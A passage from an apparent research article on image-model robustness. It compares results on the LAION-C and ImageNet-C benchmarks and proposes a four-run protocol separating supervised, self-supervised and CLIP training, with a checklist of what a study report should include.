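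The 58 models tested by Li and colleagues had much lower accuracy on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. This does not prove that the distortions are unfamiliar, since a heavily damaged image is hard for any model. They chose the highest distortion strengths so that either people or a ViT-B would do no better than chance. Severe damage could also increase the FID, even if similar pictures existed in the training data.

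Exposure to corrupted images has not given CLIP a clear advantage either, since it nearly tied with supervised models on ImageNet-C in the survey by Hesse and colleagues. Testing the effect directly would require removing corrupted images from LAION and retraining CLIP, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions.

LAION-C is still useful for comparing strong models. Across nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. ImageNet-C remains relevant for users who expect blur and compression, because they benefit from models that are familiar with such damage. A study of whether a protocol helps with unfamiliar damage should report both tests and describe what the training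 data contain.

### A minimal protocol

Public checkpoints can show what is achievable at large scale, but a few controlled runs are needed to explain the differences between them. Four networks with the same architecture can connect supervised training on ImageNet with CLIP training on web images, in steps that each change one main factor:

| Run | Images | Objective | Change from the previous run |
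|---|---|---|---|
| A | ImageNet-1k | Supervised | – |
| B | ImageNet-1k | Self-supervised | Labels and loss |
| C | 1.28 million web images | Self-supervised | Source of the images |
| D | The same web images, with captions | CLIP | Captions and loss |

If $y_A$ to $y_D$ are the four scores on a test, the total difference splits into three parts:

$$y_D - y_A = (y_B - y_A) + (y_C - y_B) + (y_D - y_C).$$

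The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Labels might matter more on web images than on ImageNet, and a supervised run on web images would test this if good labels were available. All four runs should process the same number of images at the same resolution. Augmentation should match as closely as possible between runs A and B, and between runs C and D. A fifth run could repeat A with adversarial training.

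Repeating the four main runs with two architectures, such as ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, and three random seeds would make 24 runs. At 300 passes each, they would process about 9.2 billion images in total. Judging by its name, the LAION-2B ConvNeXt-B checkpoint in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* processed 13 billion on its own. Self-supervised methods use several views of each image, so the 24 runs would take somewhat more compute than an estimate based on the image count.

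CLIP will probably be weak with only 1.28 million captions, so C and D also need a larger version. Liu, Zhang and colleagues have already trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, so that pair could be tested on sketches, corruptions and attacks without new pre-training. The public checkpoints can then show whether a difference keeps the same direction when models are trained on hundreds of millions of images. If it does not, the results of the small runs cannot be used to explain the large models.

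Each backbone should be tested frozen, with a linear layer trained on the same images, and again after full fine-tuning. CLIP's zero-shot results should go in a separate column. The attacks should include AutoAttack and cover several strengths. A defended system should also be tested with attacks designed for its defence.

A report on such a study should include:

- the full identifier of each checkpoint, its image-encoder parameters, resolution, data source and number of images seen
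- reference accuracy and raw accuracy for every test, from which readers can calculate relative scores
- the difference for every matched pair, with an interval that treats families as the independent units
- the average after leaving out each family
- the number of tuning trials and the hours used for each backbone
- any overlap between the training images and the type of shift in the test
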